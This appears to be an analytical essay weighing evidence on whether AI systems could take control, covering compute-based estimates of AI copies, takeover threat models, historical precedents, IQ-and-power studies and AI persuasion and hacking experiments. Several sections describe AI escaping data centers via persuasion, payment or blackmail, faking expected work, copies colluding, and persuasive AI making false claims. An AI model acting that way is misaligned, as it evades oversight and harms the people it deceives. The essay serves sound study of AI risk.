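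Karnofsky gets his number of AIs from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, on the assumption that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power that went into training could therefore run a single copy for:

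10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

It could equally run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies wouldn't sleep, so they would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees. Karnofsky considers this only a starting point, because the AIs could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

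The calculation gives a total amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If the company's computers took a year to train the model, they could run about 300 million copies at once. If they took four months, they could run about 900 million.

Several of these inputs now look different. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. If it arrives earlier, there will be less computing power and so fewer copies. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 below 10^27 calculations, less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. But each copy may need less computing power than Karnofsky assumed. A language model that uses 50 billion of its internal numbers for each fragment of a word does about 100 billion calculations to produce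 that fragment. At ten fragments a second, that comes to 10^12 calculations a second.

| Calculations to train the model | Calculations per second for each copy | Copies that could run for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^27 | 10^14 | 317,000 |
| 10^27 | 10^13 | 3.2 million |
| 10^27 | 10^12 | 32 million |

The cost of running a copy also depends on how much reasoning it does. Models now solve difficult problems partly by reasoning at length, as o3 did with Chollet's puzzles, so a copy working at its best may cost much more to run than one that is just writing. The range matters because 300,000 tireless engineers would amount to a very large company but not a rival civilization. Amodei expects "millions of instances", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as Karnofsky's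 300 million.

This version of the argument avoids two of the critics' main objections. It doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence on which a machine scores far above Einstein, because each copy only has to match a skilled employee at jobs that companies already know how to hire for. It also doesn't depend on a lone genius, so the modest careers of most people with exceptional IQs don't count against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what an AI's effective power depends on besides cognitive abilities: its autonomy, access to resources, the authority people delegate to it, how well its parts coordinate, and the institutions and controls around it. Karnofsky assumes human-level ability and relies on resources and coordination instead, so he has to explain where the AIs would get them.

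### Getting out of the data center

The company that ran the copies would own their computers and could switch them off. Karnofsky agrees that this would be an obstacle for the AIs, but he thinks they could establish a "headquarters" beyond anyone's reach. They might use persuasion, payment or blackmail to get people to rent servers for them. The property would officially belong to a human, so the authorities might have no reason to look at it. Or the AIs might exploit security flaws to stay on the company's computers and fake the work it expected. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

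Karnofsky expects people to do most of the preparation for an AI takeover themselves. He argues that AI will be profitable, so companies will run huge numbers of copies and may put them in charge of robots and military drones. If people instead kept human-level AI to a few machines, a copy that escaped could multiply on all the others. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks."

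Karnofsky answers those who think software can't hurt anyone by imagining a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilization using only the internet. We would be right to worry about them, but they would have their own farms and power stations, and we couldn't turn them off. Karnofsky's AIs would start out on our computers and electricity. His comparison with Intel has a similar gap, since Intel's employees have chip factories to work in. In the economists' bottleneck model, hundreds of millions of extra minds with no extra equipment add much less than you would expect from their number.

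### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares still argue mainly from superintelligence, comparing humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. But according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they also suggest that a machine akin to a "moderately genius human" would beat us. It could think faster than we do and work around the clock. It could also copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human takes about 20 years to grow up, and the copies would all share one goal.

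Defenders cite Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, as evidence that software can acquire resources. It asked for money to hire a server, and donations from its audience have left it with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This shows how easily an AI can find people willing to give it money, though these donors knew they were giving to an AI and had no reason to feel threatened.

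In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that can reproduce. So Sable at first relies on its speed and ability to copy itself, but it wins with the kind of technology that Kelly and Brooks doubt anyone could invent so quickly.

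*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides the book's central claim into four parts, all of which have to be true. Reviewers disagreed sharply about the part labeled "Overpowers", which is that a hostile superintelligence would escape containment and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The reviewer for The Argument considered it the strongest in the book, and compared humans facing a superintelligence to small children facing their parents. A five-year-old who has spilled superglue is astonished that a parent can work out what happened, although the glue is all over the child's hands. The reviewer thinks our plans for trapping a superintelligence would be about as good as a kindergarten class's plan to steal cookies. But parents also own the house, hold the money and can pick the child up, while an AI would at first be cleverer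 than people without having that kind of control over them. The review's other argument doesn't depend on cleverness. Even if security experts designed a perfect prison for an AI, the reviewer doubts that people would follow the design, given that the United States hasn't managed to keep its best chips from reaching China.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025) calls the same step the weakest link. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Yet they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. The reviewer suspects living things, wars and elections are too complex for any mind to predict without slow experiments. This is a fair objection to the one-week estimate, although an engineer needn't predict everything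 about an organism to make a dangerous one.

The reviewer also objects to the book's comparisons with chess, because a rogue AI would start with far fewer pieces than governments and companies. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb and the mathematicians who broke Nazi codes helped win the Second World War, but power went to leaders who already commanded the factories and armies. One of those physicists, Leo Szilard, organized an unsuccessful petition in 1945 to restrain the use of the bomb.

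Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects on more practical grounds that people could strengthen every obstacle Sable gets past. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could check their orders, and cheap AI programs could read everything a suspect model writes. Kraus also finds it implausible that Sable's makers do no real safety testing even though it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

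Some reviewers complained that the book hardly defends its assumptions. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, says it skips over why safeguards would inevitably fail. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), says the introduction gives two sentences to the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, which she thinks the whole argument requires. Yudkowsky replied that the argument doesn't require it. If human-level copies are enough to defeat us, he has a point that AIs could take power without such a leap, but if the copies improved slowly, people would have time to catch some of them misbehaving.

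Part of the trouble is that few people who warn of power-seeking AI discuss at length what they mean by "power", as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes. The paper also notes that a leading theorem about power-seeking treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An AI could gain power in that sense by learning chemistry, without anyone else losing any. Control over people is different because they can resist it.

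### Five hundred men in Mexico

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had already described three cases in which a small group overcame a huge disadvantage in resources, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and captured the capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the bigger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor too. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops and sometimes from enemies with more cannons.

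Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain Cortés's conquest of Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have succeeded. In his view, the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practiced in earlier conquests. He concludes that an AI somewhat better than its opponents in technology and cunning might take over without godlike inventions.

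Matthew Barnett, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares, disputed this in an exchange under the post. He cited books by Jared Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann that attribute much of the Europeans' success to the diseases they brought. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed their emperor and then his heir, which led to the civil war Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans couldn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late 19th century.

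Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had no help from disease, and that Cortés had captured the emperor and won important allies before smallpox struck. Even if disease had removed 90 percent of an empire's strength, he said, a force that had faced odds of 10,000 to 1 would still have faced 1,000 to 1. Barnett replied that when a society loses nine-tenths of its people, its chain of command collapses, so it doesn't carry on as a smaller version of itself. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

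Local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison than disease. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors in the final assault. The Tlaxcalans and others fought because they resented Aztec rule. Stories about how easily the Spaniards outwitted everyone may also be unreliable, since much of the written record comes from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner explains in *The Aztec Empire* that they presented the conquest as a just war and the native people as childlike.

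Kokotajlo accepts that allies were crucial, so instead of humans fighting robots, he imagines a war between people and other people with AI advisers. The side with the advisers wins, and the advisers end up as its real rulers. This is a more plausible use of the precedent, because human societies have plenty of resentful factions for an AI to recruit. But small expeditions could also fail badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose force Cortés had defeated on the coast, later led about 300 men inland through Florida, and only four survivors reached Mexico. Cortés also didn't depend on his opponents to stay alive in the way that an AI would depend on power stations run by its opponents.

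### What more intelligence can't speed up

Amodei's position falls between the critics' and the defenders'. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", whose millions of members are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run laboratory equipment by computer. He rejects the idea that they would transform the world in seconds or days, saying that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the idea that they would add very little.

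Like the economists, Amodei asks how much extra thinking adds when other inputs are scarce. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists five things that limit it. He was writing about benefits such as cures for disease, and the limits apply somewhat differently to an AI trying to take control.

| Limit | One of Amodei's examples | Effect on an AI seeking control |
| --- | --- | --- |
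| Speed of the outside world | Cells grow and people reply at their own pace | Slows weapons research more than hacking |
| Missing data | Physicists lack the accelerator data to choose between theories | Matters for new inventions, less for known methods |
| Complexity | Chaotic systems stay unpredictable | Makes detailed long-range plans unreliable |
| Constraints from humans | Laws and habits hold back useful technologies | The AI could break the law, but people could fight back |
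| Physical law | Chips can hold only so many transistors | Binds both sides |

The fourth limit changes most. A company has to show in trials that a new drug is safe, which can take years, but a weapon's developer doesn't have to show that it is safe for the people it will be used against. Amodei notes that he is describing an AI that respects such constraints, and that discussing one that didn't would mean returning to the subject of risk.

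He also expects some of the limits to loosen, as when researchers learn from cells in a dish what they used to learn from live animals. He thinks that a relatively small number of discoveries account for most progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make them at ten times the present rate or faster. For instance, scientists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial defense system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This is good evidence that a lack of ideas sometimes holds back progress, but weaker evidence for a general tenfold speedup, because discoveries that were waiting for data or equipment wouldn't have come any sooner.

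In 2024 Amodei thought AI would probably help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit the results. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he uses the same definition of powerful AI to discuss dangers, and warns that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power. In a passage that Lockwood quotes on a personal website, Amodei says AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. The two essays are compatible, because an AI could improve very quickly while its experiments still took weeks, but the timeline in the later one leaves less time to prepare.

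### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky's 300 million AIs are frightening only if they are on the same side, and critics expect them to be divided. Kraus thinks that billions of capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some of them would help stop it. Understanding AI's reviewer points out that a person can get even odds against a chess program by playing the moves another copy of it recommends, and therefore asks whether the best AI would be much smarter than people advised by the second-best AI.

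Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries doesn't help if their AIs prefer one another to us. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs relative to that of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares say that we wouldn't know how to keep any of the AIs loyal. Kraus answers that we may not need perfect loyalty, only enough to prevent widespread collusion.

Large human conspiracies usually fail because somebody talks. If each of 50,000 conspirators independently had one chance in 10,000 of exposing the plot, it would stay secret less than 1 percent of the time. But copies of a single model aren't independent. They tend to make the same choice in similar circumstances, so perhaps none of them would talk. For the same reason, a test that caught one copy would probably catch many others. Copies that work for different owners, with different instructions and information,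 aren't in similar circumstances, so they may choose differently. Karnofsky says the AIs could coordinate by email, but that doesn't explain why they would trust each other's messages.

Copies could also act together because their owner told them to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. Such a person would still need electricity, equipment and a government that didn't interfere, but could buy property and sign contracts openly and wouldn't need to hide a headquarters.

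## Evidence from people and animals on intelligence and power

No one has observed a superintelligent AI trying to take control of a country, so both sides of the dispute argue from humans and animals. Defenders of the claim say that humans are only somewhat cleverer than chimpanzees, yet decide whether chimpanzees survive. Critics say that most of the cleverest humans work for someone else. Researchers have collected good data on both comparisons, for reasons unrelated to AI.

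### Toddlers and apes

Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the other great apes. If the extra size makes us better at thinking in general, we should beat apes by about the same margin at every kind of mental task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this idea against a rival one in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. The rival idea is that humans are born with a special talent for learning from other people, and gain most of their other mental advantages by growing up among people who know things.

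Researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. Others, such as following someone's gaze, concerned other minds.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
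| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that humans just have more general intelligence. However, the averages depend on the mix of tasks, and an ape could pass some tasks by guessing, so the scores don't mean that children are twice as social.

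The children also did better on three of the four physical tasks about cause and effect, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans might specialize in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. That would fit Bostrom's view better, because finding hidden causes helps with engineering as well as persuasion.

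Another difficulty is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. Human adults are much better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and we can't tell from this study how much of that later lead comes from teaching and how much from a maturing brain.

The study didn't measure power either. A toddler who outscores every ape at copying still couldn't keep a chimpanzee in an enclosure. Human adults ran the sanctuaries and care center where the apes lived, and they relied on tools and knowledge that none of them had invented alone.

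### How Franklin's crew starved

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, who study cultural evolution, argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that shared knowledge explains human success. They think people are probably smarter than chimpanzees, but that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Their main example is the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic, who made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler for their bows, so they lashed a web of sinew to the back of each bow to stop it from breaking.

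In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and every man died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbor means "lots of fat". Starting in 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

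Franklin's men and the Netsilik had the same kind of brain, so the difference between them was in what they knew. (It was also partly in their numbers. Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed, and the Inuit hunted in small groups.)

Knowledge can also disappear while brains stay the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, bows or fish spears. They remembered these things but couldn't make them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately, and their population grew.

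Boyd and colleagues argue against Pinker, among others. Pinker holds that people can live almost anywhere because they reason out new tools and traps as they need them. He dismisses the idea of an AI takeover, yet he gives individual reasoning more credit for human dominance than Boyd and colleagues do.

These cases show how much knowledge matters when intelligence stays the same, but not what more intelligence would have done, since nobody far cleverer than Franklin's officers was there to try. Joining a culture also requires some mental ability, which is why Amundsen could learn from the Netsilik in two winters and a chimpanzee couldn't have done so in a lifetime.

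Bostrom says that humans became dominant by accumulating knowledge, which better brains allowed them to pass on. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* asked why he focuses on general intelligence, since the improvement that mattered might have been specific to storing and communicating information. If so, the participant suggested, we should expect great power to come from better languages, more bandwidth, and better storage and retrieval.

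Another participant thought that the abilities of people 20,000 years ago were closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours, although their brains were like ours. Someone replied that these people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The dates support the reply. According to Boyd and colleagues, humans had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, long before anyone could write. But they relied on clothing and hunting methods learned from their elders, so even this early success doesn't separate the effects of intelligence from those of culture.

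### Knowledge that copies perfectly

The cultural explanation gives less credit to the individual mind, but it doesn't clearly help the critics, because AI systems are very good at passing on knowledge. Every copy of a trained model has all the skills of the original, so a developer with a backup would not lose those skills the way the Polar Inuit lost their kayaks for two generations after an epidemic among their elders.

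This advantage has limits. Combining what two copies have learned on separate jobs is harder than duplicating either copy. Models also learn mainly from records, and a lot of useful knowledge, like a hunter's feel for safe ice, may never have been recorded. One member of the reading group doubted that transmission was holding AI back at all, and thought it needed better algorithms instead.

People can also copy, which is a more serious problem for the comparison with chimpanzees. Apes that watched a human solve a simple problem copied the solution about one time in ten, so they are unlikely to adopt human inventions. The Polar Inuit, by contrast, took up the kayak as soon as they saw how to make one. People facing an AI could likewise adopt any of its methods that they could observe and understand, and other AI systems could help them understand more. To keep its lead, the AI would have to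 hide its methods, use methods too complicated for anyone to follow, or act before anyone could catch up, none of which our ancestors had to do to stay ahead of chimpanzees.

### Who becomes a chief executive

Critics prefer to compare people with other people. Chollet observed that those with the highest IQs don't take over the world, and Yudkowsky answered that humans differ too little from one another for this to be evidence about machines. Barak and Edelman cited the Swedish army's entrance tests, which are an unusually good check on Chollet's observation because for decades nearly every young man in the country took them at about 18.

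Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used records for 1.3 million men, of whom about 26,000 became chief executives. The median head of a large company had scored higher than 83 percent of men on the cognitive test. He also did better than 92 percent in a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and emotional stability, and he was taller than 74 percent. (Patel's suspicion that intelligence matters less than height may hold for presidents, but it doesn't hold for these executives.)

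The weights for predicting who became a chief executive were 58 percent for the psychologist's rating, 31 percent for the cognitive test and 12 percent for height. An extra centimeter of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points. The median head of a large company was in the top 5 percent of men by this weighting. Yet for every such executive, more than a hundred men in lower management had a better combination of traits. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient.

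Critics can fairly cite this result, though it doesn't show that intelligence is unimportant. About 17 percent of the large-company executives came from the top 4 percent of men on the cognitive test, so a man in that group was almost five times as likely as other men to run a large company. Most men in the group never ran one, because there are very few large companies.

For the "noncognitive" score, the psychologists rated how outgoing a man was and whether he was willing to take responsibility, which bears on how well he would deal with people. Bostrom counts skill at influencing people as a cognitive superpower. The Swedish data show that something besides test scores helps people get to the top, but part of it may be a skill that Bostrom already counts as cognitive.

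### Who becomes a politician

Politicians' power is closer to what the takeover argument is about than executives' power over a company. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, studied more than 200,000 people who ran for Swedish local councils or parliament between 1982 and 2010. They had test scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. Winning candidates scored higher than losing ones, mayors scored higher than ordinary councilors, and members of parliament scored highest. Mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above other men, and members of parliament averaged 0.84, or about 13 IQ points.

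Family advantages don't explain most of the gap in scores between elected politicians and the population. The politicians also outscored their own brothers, by about 70 percent as much, and their fathers' incomes were distributed much like the country's. But the cleverest groups in the study, doctors followed by academic economists and political scientists, were not the most powerful, and the academics had some of the lowest leadership scores.

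A gap of 0.84 standard deviations sounds modest. Suppose, however, that the scores of members of parliament form a bell curve of the same width as everyone else's, only shifted upward. If one man scores *d* standard deviations higher than another, his chance of reaching parliament is greater by a factor of:

e^(0.84 × *d*)

Scoring one standard deviation higher in intelligence then multiplies a man's chance of entering Parliament by 2.3, and scoring two higher multiplies it by 5.4. Parliament has only 349 seats, so a man with five times the usual chance will still almost certainly never sit there. Nearly all brilliant people can therefore be powerless even though intelligence substantially improves their odds.

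### Whether ability levels off at the top

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) looks like the best evidence for the critics. Among 59,000 Swedish men, average cognitive ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then stopped rising, at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, despite earning twice as much (Linköping University, 2023). A co-author told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and the social environment a person is born into probably play a major role at the top.

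Newer work in neighboring countries contradicts the plateau. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö studied men in Finland and Norway, more than 350,000 in each country, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). In both countries, ability rose most steeply with earnings among the very highest earners. The top 1 percent scored one standard deviation above men with median earnings, and hardly any of them had very low scores.

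*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an early draft of the Finnish half of the comparison, reports that 29 percent of the top 1 percent of earners had the highest possible score on the army's nine-point scale. In Sweden, the share with that score falls steeply near the top of the earnings distribution. Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery. It may arise because the Finnish figures include income from a man's own business, while the Swedish ones cover wages. Even so, among the Swedish executives Adams and colleagues studied, those with better traits tended to earn more, with no sign of a plateau.

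Critics shouldn't rely on the Swedish plateau, because the evidence from Finland and Norway goes against it. Pay is also a poor measure of power. A Swedish mayor is responsible for a town's schools and elderly care, on a salary that is typically in the top 5 percent but well below that of a large company's head.

Terviö also mentions a study of inventors by Philippe Aghion and others, which is relevant to Bostrom's technology research superpower. About 7 percent of Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning had filed patents, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. Intelligence evidently helps people invent, though an inventor's employer often owns the result.

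### Extrapolating beyond people

None of these studies provides much evidence about a mind far beyond ours, partly because the Swedish army's scale doesn't distinguish among the highest scorers. Its top mark covers the top 4 percent of men and begins at an IQ of about 126, so John von Neumann would have received the same mark as the cleverest boy in an ordinary school class. The data therefore can't even test Chollet's claim about people with the very highest IQs.

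Extending the trend far enough gives implausible results. In the formula for members of parliament, an advantage of ten standard deviations multiplies a candidate's chances by about 4,400. Nobody has ever been ten standard deviations above average, and there is no reason to think the same curve holds that far out. The benefit might fade, as Hanania expects, or grow, as it seems to among Finnish earners.

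The conscripts were also competing with one another. When thousands of clever people want the same post, the choice depends on luck or charm instead. The Swedish results are therefore a better guide to an AI with many near-equals than to one with none, which is the case Bostrom describes.

The comparison between species does involve a large gap in intelligence, but we have only one example of it. Humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, language, hands, length of childhood and willingness to cooperate with strangers, and we can't rerun evolution with only one of these changed. Davis's elephants show that brain size alone is not enough, and so do Neanderthals, who had brains about as big as ours but never spread beyond part of Eurasia.

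Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. There are now hundreds of millions of dogs and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Dogs obtained food and shelter by getting along with a more powerful species, but they did not gain control over it, and people still decide which dogs may breed.

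## Evidence on AI persuasion, strategy and hacking

AI systems now compete directly with people at changing minds, predicting events and finding security flaws, and the results are more relevant to machines than evidence from dogs or Swedish conscripts. These tasks are parts of social manipulation, strategizing and hacking, three of Bostrom's superpowers. Bostrom measures all three against an AI's opponents rather than the whole of civilization, since opponents can respond. An AI could beat any one person at these tasks and still fall short of that standard, because people can refuse a request, change their plans or repair what a hacker has broken.

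### Champion debaters against chatbots

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, matched people online for short debates against either another person or GPT-4, a leading model at the time. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved toward its side were about 82 percent higher than in debates between two people. For example, if a third of people would have moved toward a human debater, nearly half would have moved toward GPT-4. Without the personal details, GPT-4's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

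Newer models have beaten much stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics. The table gives the average change in agreement, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

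| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
| --- | --- |
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours studying and practicing against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written in their place at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead but didn't eliminate it.

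When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Without those limits, it wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. MIRI told Davis that saving time could be decisive in a contest, and it was decisive in this one, since the AI argued no better than a champion under the same limits. But a website could also remove the AI's lead by limiting message length, if it could tell which users were machines.

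The AI used its extra space to make factual claims, some of them false. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader who got more things wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by several of the same researchers, had already shown that methods for making models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An AI that wasn't constrained to tell the truth would therefore lose little persuasiveness by making claims up, at least until somebody checked them.

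Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From an opinion to an action

A takeover would depend on what people did, and an AI that is good at changing opinions isn't necessarily good at changing behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues tested behavior in a further experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. People who talked to them gave about 7 pence more than a control group, while people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. When participants got another chance to donate four and a half months later, neither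 conversation had a detectable effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment comes close to testing this, but most people don't think giving a few pence to a children's charity is against their interests. An AI that asked someone to copy it out of a data center, or to mix the vials in Yudkowsky's DNA story, would be asking for much more. The act might be illegal and impossible to undo, and the person might talk to a colleague first. An ethics committee probably wouldn't approve a realistic test of such a request.

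An AI wouldn't have to persuade the average person, though. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would do something dangerous for a persuasive stranger, and one in 100 would report the request. If an AI approached 20,000 people, on average two would help it and 200 would report it. These proportions are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the AI would probably need to work out beforehand whom to ask.

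Personal details of the kind that helped GPT-4 in its debates might make that easier. How much it matters that persuasion fades also depends on the task. A person has to stay persuaded for only an afternoon to mix a few vials, but for months to guard a secret headquarters. AI has surpassed expert persuaders in one kind of conversation, but that is still well short of being able to get people to do anything.

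### A tie between forecasters and bots

Strategy is harder to test because long plans take years to succeed or fail, as Barak and Edelman emphasized. The best data are on forecasting, which is one part of strategy.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars. In spring 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by August 20 a bot was leading the summer cup and AI held five of the top ten places. He works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems finished first and second when the cup ended in September, AFP reported, and it was the first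 time an AI had won.

With only fifty questions, luck could have greatly affected the result. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. But if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 percent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July, using its own set of questions, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

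Narayanan and Kapoor think trained teams already forecast almost as well as anyone can. If so, the bots should stay level with the professionals. If the bots can instead keep improving, they should soon be clearly ahead. The bots improved too little between spring and summer to show which is true.

Wilson's results are also relevant to the argument that large numbers of AIs would be formidable. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, a much wider margin than the ten best bots lost by. Many of the 274 were weak, so this is little evidence of how 274 copies of the best bot would do. But averaging the copies' forecasts would not correct any mistake they all shared.

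### Opponents who answer back

Board games test strategy better than election forecasting does, because a rival who notices a strategy can change course, whereas a forecast rarely changes how people vote. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. It ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Nobody had told the other players that they were facing a program, so they had little reason to look for its weaknesses.

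People who know they are dealing with an AI can look for its weaknesses. In spring 2025 Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Employees talked it into giving them discounts, and the shop lost money. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the losses are poor evidence about what AI can do now. But the employees needed no technical skill to get the discounts, only some persistence, and an AI attempting a takeover would face more determined opponents.

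A tie with ten forecasters on questions that don't fight back is a long way from beating intelligent opponents, as Bostrom's strategizing superpower requires.

### Two years of review, then sixty hours

AI has come closest to Bostrom's standard in hacking. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found in July with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One was against HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength.

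Halving a key's strength in bits reduces the work needed to break it by far more than half. A key with a strength of 128 bits takes about 2^128 steps to break, while one with a strength of 64 bits takes about 2^64, which is 18 quintillion times fewer.

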